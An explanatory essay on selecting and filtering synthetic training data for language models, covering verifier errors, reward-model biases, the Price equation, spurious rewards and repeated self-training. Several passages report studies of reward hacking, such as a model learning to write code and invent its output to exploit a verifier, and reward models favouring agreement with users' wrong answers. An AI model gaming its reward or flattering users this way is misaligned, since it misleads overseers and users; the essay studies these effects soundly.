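Zhou and colleagues also compared the effects of rejecting right programs and accepting wrong ones. They drew 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944, with the same number of programs for each problem in every set. Discarding three-quarters of the right programs before choosing the training set lowered the success rate by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the chosen programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. Using half as many wrong programs, and discarding a matching share of right ones, lowered it by 0.87 points, about what would be expected from the wrong programs alone.

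A false negative does little harm here because the developer can use another right program instead. This is easy in the experiment partly because wrong programs pass only if the researchers add them, so precision stays at 1 however many right programs they discard. With an ordinary filter with f = 0.1, by contrast, cutting t from 0.9 to 0.225 lowers precision from 0.69 to 0.36 on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, because wrong responses pass at the same rate as before while most right ones are rejected.

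The experiment also guarantees that every problem stays in the training data. In practice, false negatives often fall on particular problems. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) found this when training a 7-billion-parameter model on programs written by a stronger model, which also wrote the tests used to filter them. Requiring a program to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse, because the stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. With the amount of data held constant, programs that passed at least 60% to 80% of their tests generally made better training data than programs that passed all of them.

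Human experts judged only 21% of these tests both correct and complete, and 49% of the programs that failed them passed tests written by junior programmers. When Gureja and colleagues relaxed the threshold on the simplest tests, performance on a difficult benchmark fell slightly, but relaxing it on more thorough tests helped. With the same problems, training on solutions that passed still gave results 3 points better than training on solutions that failed.

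A larger sampling budget can return dropped problems to the training set if the filter is strict enough. Zhou and colleagues compared 8 and 32 samples per problem, with 900 programs in each training set. When programs had to pass every test, the larger budget added 1.62 points. When the filter accepted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, it added 0.31, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight samples with the strict filter beat 32 with the loose one by 1.78 points. The strict filter takes no more compute to run per program, but fewer programs pass, so filling a training set of a given size requires generating more of them.

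### When the filter is also the reward

Under reinforcement learning, a false negative withholds a good example and also trains the model to make that response less likely. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same prompt. They flipped a quarter of the correct verdicts either on right programs, creating false negatives, or on wrong ones, creating false positives. During training, 69.6% of the model's own responses were right with an accurate verifier, compared with 62.9% with false positives and 60.8% with false negatives, so false negatives did at least as much damage. False negatives were also worse on held-out problems, by 1.90 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out that false positives were worse.

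False negatives and false positives affect different groups of responses. If the verifier is accurate, a group in which every response is right gives GRPO no training signal. A false negative makes the rewards in that group differ, which pushes the model away from a right answer. False positives can't affect such a group because it contains no wrong responses.

Even so, reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted every test result for some groups of responses. Inverting 20% of groups kept the average reward within 1 point of the reward from error-free training, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Each inverted group pushes the model in the wrong direction, but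 the correct groups outnumber them. The errors were random and changed each time a problem came up, so the model had nothing consistent to exploit.

### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, which the models initially got right about 20% of the time. With an accurate verifier, accuracy rose to about 90%. Random errors and consistent false negatives slowed training but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

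Consistent false positives did lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier passed any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept working through problems correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, and its success rate fell almost to zero. The difference depended largely on whether responses containing the word were initially better or worse than average.

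The initial false positive rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the true one, and another that accepted close answers only if they erred in one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating. With both verifiers, the false positive rate climbed close to 100% during training.

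A similar thing may have happened with a real judge. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's true reward peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests, and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.871. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and couldn't identify which of its errors were responsible.

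The main reason to doubt that the proportional rule holds for every filter is that a filter's errors may follow a pattern. Zhou and colleagues added wrong programs that the unit tests had caught, and these probably failed in many different ways. A real filter's false positives are the wrong responses it can't catch, and these may well share a feature, such as mishandling a special case that the tests never cover. Training on them teaches the model that feature, so they could do more harm than the same number of varied mistakes. The next model would then produce more of them, which would raise f, and the precision measured on the first batch would overestimate the precision of the second.

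## How much of the selected advantage does the trained model keep?

A model fine-tuned on responses selected by a reward model can inherit part of the reward model's error, because much of that error is a property of the text. If the reward model scores long answers too high, the kept answers will be longer than average, and a model fine-tuned on them will write longer answers that also score too high. This differs from selective breeding, where the breeder's equation counts only the genetic part of a ram's advantage because his lambs don't inherit the weight he gained from good pasture.

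### Which errors a model can learn

A model can't learn a judge's random errors, because they don't depend on the text. An answer that happens to get an 8 instead of a 7 has the same words either way. The developer may have kept a worse response because of the error, so some of the selection was wasted. The judge's random errors on the trained model's new answers will average zero again, so the part of the score gain that came from random error disappears after training.

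Idiosyncratic error mostly disappears too. Suppose an odd turn of phrase leads a reward model to overrate one answer about why bread rises. Fine-tuning on that answer makes the phrase slightly more likely in answers about bread, but doesn't affect answers about tax law. However, a model trained for many passes over a small dataset may memorise the overrated answers and reproduce them almost word for word, in which case its scores will stay inflated on the training prompts but not on new ones.

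Systematic error survives training because thousands of kept responses share the feature that causes it, such as length. Such features can also be easier to learn than quality. Every training example shows the model how long an answer should be, but a correct date in one answer doesn't teach it the dates that other questions ask for. The model therefore also can't inherit some of the true quality in the selected responses, since a response may have been the best of sixteen only because of a lucky guess.

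### The Price equation

George Price's equation, which he derived for evolution in 1970, separates what selection does from what happens between parents and offspring:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E[w\,(z' - z)]}{\bar w}$$

Here z is any measurable trait of a response, such as its score, quality or length, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from the old model's outputs to the new model's. The weight w is the number of times a response appears in the training data (for best-of-n, 1 for the winner and 0 for the others), and w̄ is the average weight. Finally, z′ is the average value of the trait among the new outputs that a response gives rise to.

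The equation uses only averages, so it applies even though nobody can trace a new output to a single training example. The first term, selection, is the average z of the kept data minus the average z of all the responses. When z is the score, this term is the selection differential S. The second term, transmission, is the average z of the new model's outputs minus the average z of the kept data.

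The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict anything without knowing something about the transmission term. This term completely cancels selection on random error, but it is zero for a systematic error that the model learns perfectly, so all of that selected error remains. The breeder's equation assumes that transmission removes all of the selected advantage except the genetic part.

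### A length bias, worked through

Breeders have a formula for how selection on one trait changes another. Selecting dairy cows for milk yield alone tends to lower their fertility, for example, because the two traits have a negative genetic correlation. The change in the second trait is the correlated response:

$$CR_Y = i\, h_X\, r_A\, \sigma_{A_Y}$$

X is the trait the breeder selects on, and Y is the other trait. i is the selection intensity, h_X is the square root of X's heritability, r_A is the correlation between the two traits' breeding values, and σ_{A_Y} is the standard deviation of Y's breeding values. For responses, X is the score, Y might be length, and the part of a trait that the trained model reproduces is equivalent to a breeding value.

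In the earlier best-of-16 example, quality and scorer error both have a variance of 1. Suppose a quarter of the error variance comes from length. The reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation by which a response is longer than average for its prompt, and length is unrelated to quality. The rest of the error is random or idiosyncratic. Selection still raises the score by 2.50, and each independent component contributes in proportion to its variance.

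The table shows how much of the selected advantage the trained model keeps if it learns the whole length shift and none of the other error. The last two columns differ in how much of the quality it learns.

| Source of the rise in score | Kept data | Trained model, all quality learned | Trained model, a quarter of quality learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Length bonus | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
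| Other error | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.50 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| Error share | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The correlated-response formula gives the change in length. If the model learns all the quality, the heritable part of the score has a variance of 1.25 out of 2, so h_X is √(1.25/2) = 0.79. That part has a correlation of 0.447 with length, which is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The trained model's answers are therefore 1.77 × 0.79 × 0.447 × 1 = 0.62 standard deviations longer than the old model's. If the standard deviation is 60 words, that is 37 extra words per answer, which add 0.31 points to the reward model's score.

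The trained model scores lower than its training data in both scenarios. In the first, the fall from 2.50 to 1.56 is harmless because the model has lost only noise. In the second, the model has also lost three-quarters of the quality gain. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which of these losses occurred. The developer can't predict the error share either, because it depends on whether the model learns the bias more easily than the quality.

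By the same algebra, if score rises linearly with length, the fraction of the selection differential associated with length is the square of the correlation between score and length. In the example the correlation is 0.35, so length accounts for 12.5% of the 2.50 points. If longer answers in real data also tend to be better, this fraction is an upper limit on the length bias, because part of the association reflects quality.

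### How much of the reward gain was length

Length accounted for most of the reward gain in some early experiments. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer general questions (WebGPT), answer technical questions (Stack) and hold conversations (RLCD). They sorted outputs into groups spanning 20 tokens in length and compared rewards before and after training within each group, so any remaining gain couldn't be due to length.

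They also trained models with a reward that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from language models, then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Task | Length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 samples |
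|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The 2% figure is unreliable because few of the WebGPT outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty on divergence from the starting model, the outputs grew to only 120 tokens and the figure was 15%. Singhal and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative, so the length-related gain is not necessarily all error.

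Training on the length-only reward must have changed something besides the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the model trained this way wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them in 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight samples gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but these won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the divergence penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers and away from padding. A model trained without the penalty won 53%.

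They traced most of the bias to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. If those correlations also held among responses to the same prompt, length would account for 30% to 52% of the selection differential in best-of-n. Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length removed the correlation but lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

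More recent reward models are much less biased towards length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including leading ones, on 64 responses per prompt. The absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10. Squaring it suggests that length accounts for roughly 1% of the selection differential, although the correlation for a single reward model could be well above the average. By the correlated-response formula, a correlation of 0.10 means best-of-64 would change the length of the kept responses by about 0.23 standard deviations.

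Fein and colleagues also removed much of the remaining bias. They found a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, then subtracted the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The average correlation fell to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. An improvement this small would be expected if length causes only a small part of these reward models' error.

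In some reward models, the length bias has reversed. When Fein and colleagues expanded correct mathematics answers from an average of 171 words to 477, several recent models became less likely to prefer them to wrong answers. The models' developers had curated the preference data to prevent a bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Filtering training data with such a reward model would teach the trained model to be too brief.

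Trained models also show smaller length effects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that the base model's answers averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts. The average rose to 729 after reinforcement learning with a reward model on chat prompts, and fell to 400 after training with a reward model on mathematics prompts. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, statistically controlling for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged.

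Such corrections can remove too much, because some longer answers are better, but there is evidence that they help on balance. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a study in which controlling AlpacaEval for length raised its correlation with people's votes on a public chatbot-comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Biases that are harder to remove

Length is the easiest bias to measure, but other learnable errors may now matter more. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models they tested also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. Selecting with such a reward model should favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

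On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models also preferred agreement with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction from the activations didn't fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Another bias favours or penalises the writing style of particular language models. Each reward model's scores had a positive or negative correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with how typical a response was of certain models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variance in score rank. This matters most when a developer pools responses from several models, since the filter may keep responses in a favoured style over better answers. Style probably varies less when one model writes all the responses.

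Fein and colleagues didn't train models on the selected responses, so these figures measure the bias in those responses rather than how much of it a trained model would inherit. A trained model's bias can be much larger, as with the lists in the ensemble experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, because reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards what the reward models favour.

### Why the control should be random responses

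The opposite mistake is to credit the scorer with improvements that would have happened without it. In theory, training on a random sample of a model's own outputs shouldn't change the model on average. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the log-probability of the training responses, and for responses y that the model itself draws with probability p, this gradient averages zero:

$$E_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

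The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Raising the probability of every response in proportion to how often it already occurs leaves the distribution unchanged.

Real training departs from this in several ways. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model answers a one-word question correctly with probability 0.6 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 69% of the samples are correct. A model that learned to imitate these samples would improve from 60% to 69% without a scorer to select among them. If the wrong answer had been more likely than the correct one, the model would have got worse.

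Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use the expected answer format or to finish within the length limit. It can make the model worse too, as training on unfiltered attempts did in the *daVinci-Agency* experiment. A comparison with the untrained model mixes these effects with the effect of selection.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses a random control for each method of selecting training data. For a model trained on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the control is trained on a random response to each prompt. For a model trained on the K highest-scoring responses in the whole pool, the control is trained on K random responses from the pool. Each pair uses the same amount of data, written by the same model, so a difference in results should come from selecting by score.

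When responses are selected within each prompt, the model trained on selected responses and the model trained on random ones train on the same prompts. When responses are selected from the whole pool, the top K may come mostly from easy prompts, while the random ones come from all prompts. A third model, trained on random responses to the prompts that the top-K rule chose, with the same number of responses per prompt, could separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the responses. Similarly, matching the random responses to the selected ones by length would show how much of the advantage comes from length.

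These controls can show whether the scores helped only if the developer has a trusted measure of quality. If the developer compares the two models using the reward model that did the filtering, an inherited length bias will count as an improvement. The two runs also need the same number of training steps, since extra steps alone can help, as Zhou and colleagues showed with repeated programs.

### Random rewards that improved a model

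*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a gain can be unrelated to the reward. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO, but replaced the verifier's verdict with a series of worse signals. It measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain (points) |
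|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Subtracting the gain from coin-toss rewards from the 29.1-point total leaves 7.7 points, about a quarter, for the verifier's access to the correct answers. Without that control, one would have credited the verifier with all 29.1 points. The two gains may not simply add, though, because correct rewards could produce some of the same changes in a different way.

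The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or nothing from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the uninformative rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with any of the rewards, including random ones, raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. If accuracy within each type of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5. Writing code more often can therefore account for at most about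 half of the 21.4-point gain.

Memorisation is another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that portion alone, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. Random rewards might therefore have helped it reproduce answers it had memorised.

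To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them, while random rewards made training unstable and inverted rewards damaged the model. They also found that the official chat template had lowered the untrained Qwen model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying layers in the Qwen model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall.

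However, neither code nor memorised benchmarks can explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model almost never wrote code for them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved OLMo-2, a model with public training checkpoints, on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

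Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the developers switched to more task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored responses and the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5 when the responses came from the earlier checkpoint. They gained 2.9 and 13.7 when the responses came from the later one. The difference between the two gains in each comparison must therefore come from the model that was learning.

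The paper puts more weight on the best runs, in which the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%. But the 80.0% was selected as the best of 16 runs, whose average gain was only 4.5 points. Random updates may also tend to improve the model simply because a score of 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can produce any average gain. By the gradient argument, a reward that is independent of the response should push each response up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) attributes the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule blocks further increases, but a word at 90% can never reach its limit because probabilities stop at 100%. Random pushes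 then no longer cancel, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that gains from random rewards often appear even with clipping disabled.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no clipping and never directly lowers a response's probability, so the size of these gains doesn't carry over to it. A developer has to run the random control with the same model, prompts and training method as the filtered run.

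### Choosing well and learning from the choice

Well-chosen training data doesn't guarantee a better model. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in which a language model writes its own tasks, keeps those that look useful and trains on them. These systems choose tasks and updated models rather than the best of several responses, but in both cases selection and training can each go wrong.

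The first is the selection itself. Two of the systems, Agent0 and R-Zero, choose a target answer for each task by how many sampled responses support it. When Yang and colleagues drew fresh responses, support for the chosen answers was 8.6 points lower in Agent0 and 4.1 points lower in R-Zero. The difference was close to zero for targets fixed in advance. Using the same responses to choose the answers and measure their support had inflated the measured support, just as choosing the best of n responses by reward inflates the measured reward.

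In a third system, Yang and colleagues examined the second step, learning. Of 96 training updates on tasks with verifiably correct answers, 60 failed to make the correct answers more likely. They also proved that no rule based only on a model's behavior before training can always identify which updates will help, because two situations can look identical beforehand and have opposite results. In terms of the Price equation, we cannot determine transmission with certainty by measuring the selection term alone.

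Their remedy is to freeze the updated model, compare it with the current one on fresh questions, and keep it only if it does better. Across the three systems, this reduced the share of accepted updates that were harmful from 47–77% to 13–16%. In a control, accepting the same number of updates at random left that share unchanged, so the improvement didn't come merely from accepting fewer.

A smaller experiment shows how training can lose an advantage that the data contain. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 64 reference solutions that had passed the system's checks. On new questions, the models gained 2.08 points from newly solved problems but lost 2.61 points on problems they had solved before. Another method used the same solutions to correct the models' failures while also training them to preserve their successes. Models trained this way gained 2.54 points and lost 1.15, so most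 of the difference between the two methods came from forgetting less.

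## What should repeated rounds do in theory?

Developers who run several rounds of selection and training hope the gains will add up. In the earlier example, with a reliability of one half, best-of-16 raised quality by 1.25, so three rounds would ideally raise it by 3.75. The actual total depends on whether the scorer repeats its errors and on how much the new model's responses still differ in quality.

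The calculations below start from the same example, in which quality and scorer error each have a standard deviation of 1. They assume that training passes on all the quality in the kept responses. Real training loses some of it, so the totals are overestimates.

### The same scores every round

Suppose that the scorer never changes and that the model learns to produce the kept responses in exactly the proportions in which they won. Take a response that outscores a fraction u of the original model's responses. The best of n draws scores below it with probability uⁿ. After training, uⁿ is therefore the fraction of the new model's responses that score lower, and the best of n draws from the new model scores below it with probability

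$$(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$$

This is the formula for best-of-n² on the original model. By the same argument, k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to avoid drawing huge numbers of samples. It trains a model to imitate best-of-n with a small n, such as 2, then repeats the process from the improved model. Twelve exact rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-4,096, as would three exact rounds of best-of-16.

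The selection intensity of best-of-4,096 is about 3.6, compared with a total of 5.3 for three separate rounds of best-of-16. Later rounds add less because the winners' scores have only about 30% of the original variance. Quality rises by 2.56 over the three rounds instead of 3.75. But three rounds need only 48 responses per prompt instead of 4,096.

Error's share of the score gain stays at one half in every round, because selecting by score makes high scores more common but doesn't change the average quality of responses with a given score. The responses kept in the third round score 5.13 above the original average, of which 2.56 is quality and 2.56 is error. Both carry over to the model, because it reproduces the same responses.

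Real models don't match this calculation exactly, because a fine-tuned model writes new responses, and their scores have new idiosyncratic errors even if the scorer always gives the same text the same score. The calculation fits best when the scoring error is systematic and the model learns it as easily as it learns quality.

### Fresh errors and shrinking variation

Now suppose that the errors are new in every round, as a judge's random errors are, but that the new model's responses vary in quality only as much as the kept ones did. Error then has the same variance in every round, while the variance of quality shrinks:

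$$\sigma_{q,\text{new}}^2 = \sigma_q^2\,(1 - v\,h^2)$$

Here v is the fraction of the variance in scores that selection removes, about 0.70 for best-of-16. If reliability starts at one half, selection reduces the variance of quality from 1 to about 0.65. Reliability in the second round is therefore 0.65/1.65, or 0.39, and the error share rises to 61%, then to 68% in the third round.

Breeders call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect. Selection makes the selected responses more alike, partly because strengths in one trait tend to accompany weaknesses in another. A response can be selected for its excellent explanations despite a few factual errors, or for its accuracy despite being dull, so accuracy and clarity become negatively correlated among the selected responses. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* gives a two-gene example in which all four combinations start out equally common.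 Selection most favours animals with both good variants, yet afterwards those variants occur together slightly less often than they would by chance.

Quality rises by 2.82 over the three rounds, more than with exact copying, even though the error share is higher. Fresh scores add new evidence about which responses are good, whereas a fixed scorer repeats the scores it already gave. The errors in the fresh scores don't carry over to the model, so the 68% applies only to the third round's kept responses and their lead over the usual responses of the model that wrote them.

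Livestock lose less variation because offspring of the same parents inherit different combinations of genes. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, give the standard formula, in which half of the variance in each generation comes from this reshuffling. It soon replaces as much variance as selection removes. When breeders keep the top 5% of animals by their own records and heritability starts at 0.5, genetic variance settles at 73% of its original value, and each generation then gains 21% less than the first. The error share rises from 50% to 58% and stays there.

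Measured losses can be smaller. *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield* (Macedo, Christensen and Legarra, 2020) found that genetic variance among females in a breed of dairy sheep had fallen by about 13%. The Bulmer effect accounted for 10% and drift, the random loss of variation in a limited population, for 3%.

If selection continues long enough, a population may stop responding, which breeders call a selection limit. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes an experiment in which researchers bred some lines of fruit flies for resistance to alcohol and others for sensitivity. The realised heritability, which is the response divided by the selection differential, was 0.07 to 0.08 over the first 25 generations, but there was almost no response over the next ten. The selected flies still differed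 from the average, but their offspring no longer did, so practically the whole selection differential was noise.

A plateau doesn't prove that the variation has run out. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* describes mice bred for longer shinbones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. They were still responding to selection at generation 17 and were estimated to reach their limit around generation 90. Mice from a similar population, bred for running on wheels or building nests, stopped responding after 20 to 25 generations, possibly because natural selection opposed the change.

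### Fresh errors and restored variation

After selection, a language model may regain variation more fully than a flock of sheep does. It samples words at random, so it can write responses unlike any in its training data, and the developer can add new prompts. In biology, mutation also restores variation, but more slowly. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even genetically uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, because mutations create new variation.

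If the new model's responses vary in quality as much as the old model's did, and the reward model's errors are new each round, every round has the same effect as the first. Quality rises by 1.25 per round, or 3.75 over three rounds, and the error share stays at one half.

This can't continue forever on tasks where quality has a maximum. If a model solves a problem half the time, the variance of correctness is 0.25. Once it solves the problem 95% of the time, the variance is below 0.05 and the verifier has few failures left to remove, even if the wording of its answers still varies widely.

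### A retrained scorer

Developers can also collect new labels on the latest model's responses and train a new reward model before each round. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit using their curve for reinforcement learning, which differs slightly from the one for best-of-n:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As before, d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one. Each stage covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding the k stages gives

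$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Three stages add 1.10βd and nine stages add twice as much.

A new reward model of the same kind is just as noisy as the old one, so retraining does not change the α term, which already reflects selection on noise. Retraining reduces only the loss from β, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, because the new reward model is trained on current responses.

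The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It must fail when the stages become very short, because the curve is infinitely steep at zero. Adding distances amounts to assuming that each new model's responses vary as much as the last one's did. With exact copying, three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, which covers a distance of 2.71. Adding the three single-round distances of 1.35 would give about 4.06.

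By the same argument, retraining shrinks the loss in the best-of-n curve, R = d(α − βd), from βd² to βd²/k. The last two rows of the table use the earlier figures for this curve (an error share of one half under very weak selection and a peak at best-of-1,000) and assume that variation is restored.

| Assumptions | Quality gain after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Error share in round 3 |
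|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, exact copying | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 50% |
| Fresh errors, no variation restored | 1.25 | 2.14 | 2.82 | 68% |
| Fresh errors, variation restored as in livestock | 1.25 | 2.33 | 3.36 | 56% |
| Fresh errors, variation fully restored | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 50% |
| Scorer fails on unfamiliar responses, never retrained | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 120% |
| Scorer fails on unfamiliar responses, retrained before each round | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 64% |

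The error share exceeds 100% in the fifth row because the score rises by 2.50 in the third round while quality falls by 0.49. Retraining prevents that decline, but the error share stays at its first-round level of 64%. If the scorer had only independent normal noise, β would be zero and retraining would add nothing beyond fresh errors.

Retraining the reward model may leave β closer to its original value than to zero. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the flaws that a model had exploited. A model trained against the new version still improved at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising, mostly because it exploited different flaws.

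### Where a graded score leads in the long run

With only three rounds, the size of the random error matters a lot. Theories of unlimited retraining describe where the process ends up, which depends more on systematic error.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a model that trains only on selected outputs of its previous version. In each round, people see n candidates and choose one, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula extended to n options. The theory assumes that the model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly and that the reward r behind people's choices has a maximum, r\*. The average of eʳ then rises in every round by at least

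$$\frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r^*}}$$

As in the breeder's equation, the gain from each round depends on how much variation in reward remains. Over repeated rounds, the average reward rises to its maximum, the variance in reward falls to zero, and the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs.

The title's claim about human preferences holds because r is defined as whatever determines people's choices. If a reward model makes the choices instead, the same proof shows only that the trained model will maximise the reward model's score. If the highest-scoring responses are overrated, the trained model will converge on them.

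The variance vanishes because the reward has a maximum. With very many candidates, one round multiplies the probability of each response by eʳ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If scores were normally distributed with no upper limit, this would raise the average score by the variance and leave the variance unchanged, so every round would add the same amount to the average. The error share would also stay constant, as in the calculation with exact copying.

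*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random noise to people's choices. If the noise has the same distribution for every response, it doesn't change which responses win in the end. With many candidates, though, noise that varies between responses can change the outcome, because the process maximises the average of e raised to the noisy reward. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation s then has the same effect as adding s²/2 to the reward. If a judge's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1 for poetry and no noise for prose, the random error systematically favours poetry, effectively giving it an extra half point in every round.

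Zhao and colleagues also prove that training only on selected outputs is unstable, meaning that a small error in the reward can completely change the final model. Suppose two kinds of answer have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. If the scorer overrates the second kind by 0.02, repeated rounds of training will eventually eliminate the first. The loss of quality here is tiny, but a larger systematic error could eliminate much better answers.

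Mixing in fixed reference data, such as human writing or the original model's outputs, can stabilise the process. The guarantee in Zhao and colleagues requires reference data to make up more than 1 − 1/n of the training data, where n is the number of candidates. That threshold is half for two candidates and 94% for sixteen. A smaller share may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, training on selected images alone skewed the proportions of different objects, while a mixture with two-thirds real data kept them roughly even.

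Using more than one reward can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) analyzes training in which one of two rewards is chosen at random to select each response. If the best responses by one reward score poorly on the other, the model settles on a mixture of the responses each reward favors, in roughly the proportions in which the rewards are used. The variance never disappears, but the model stops improving because the two rewards pull it in opposite directions and their effects cancel out. This happens even though each batch of kept responses still beats the average on the reward that selected it.

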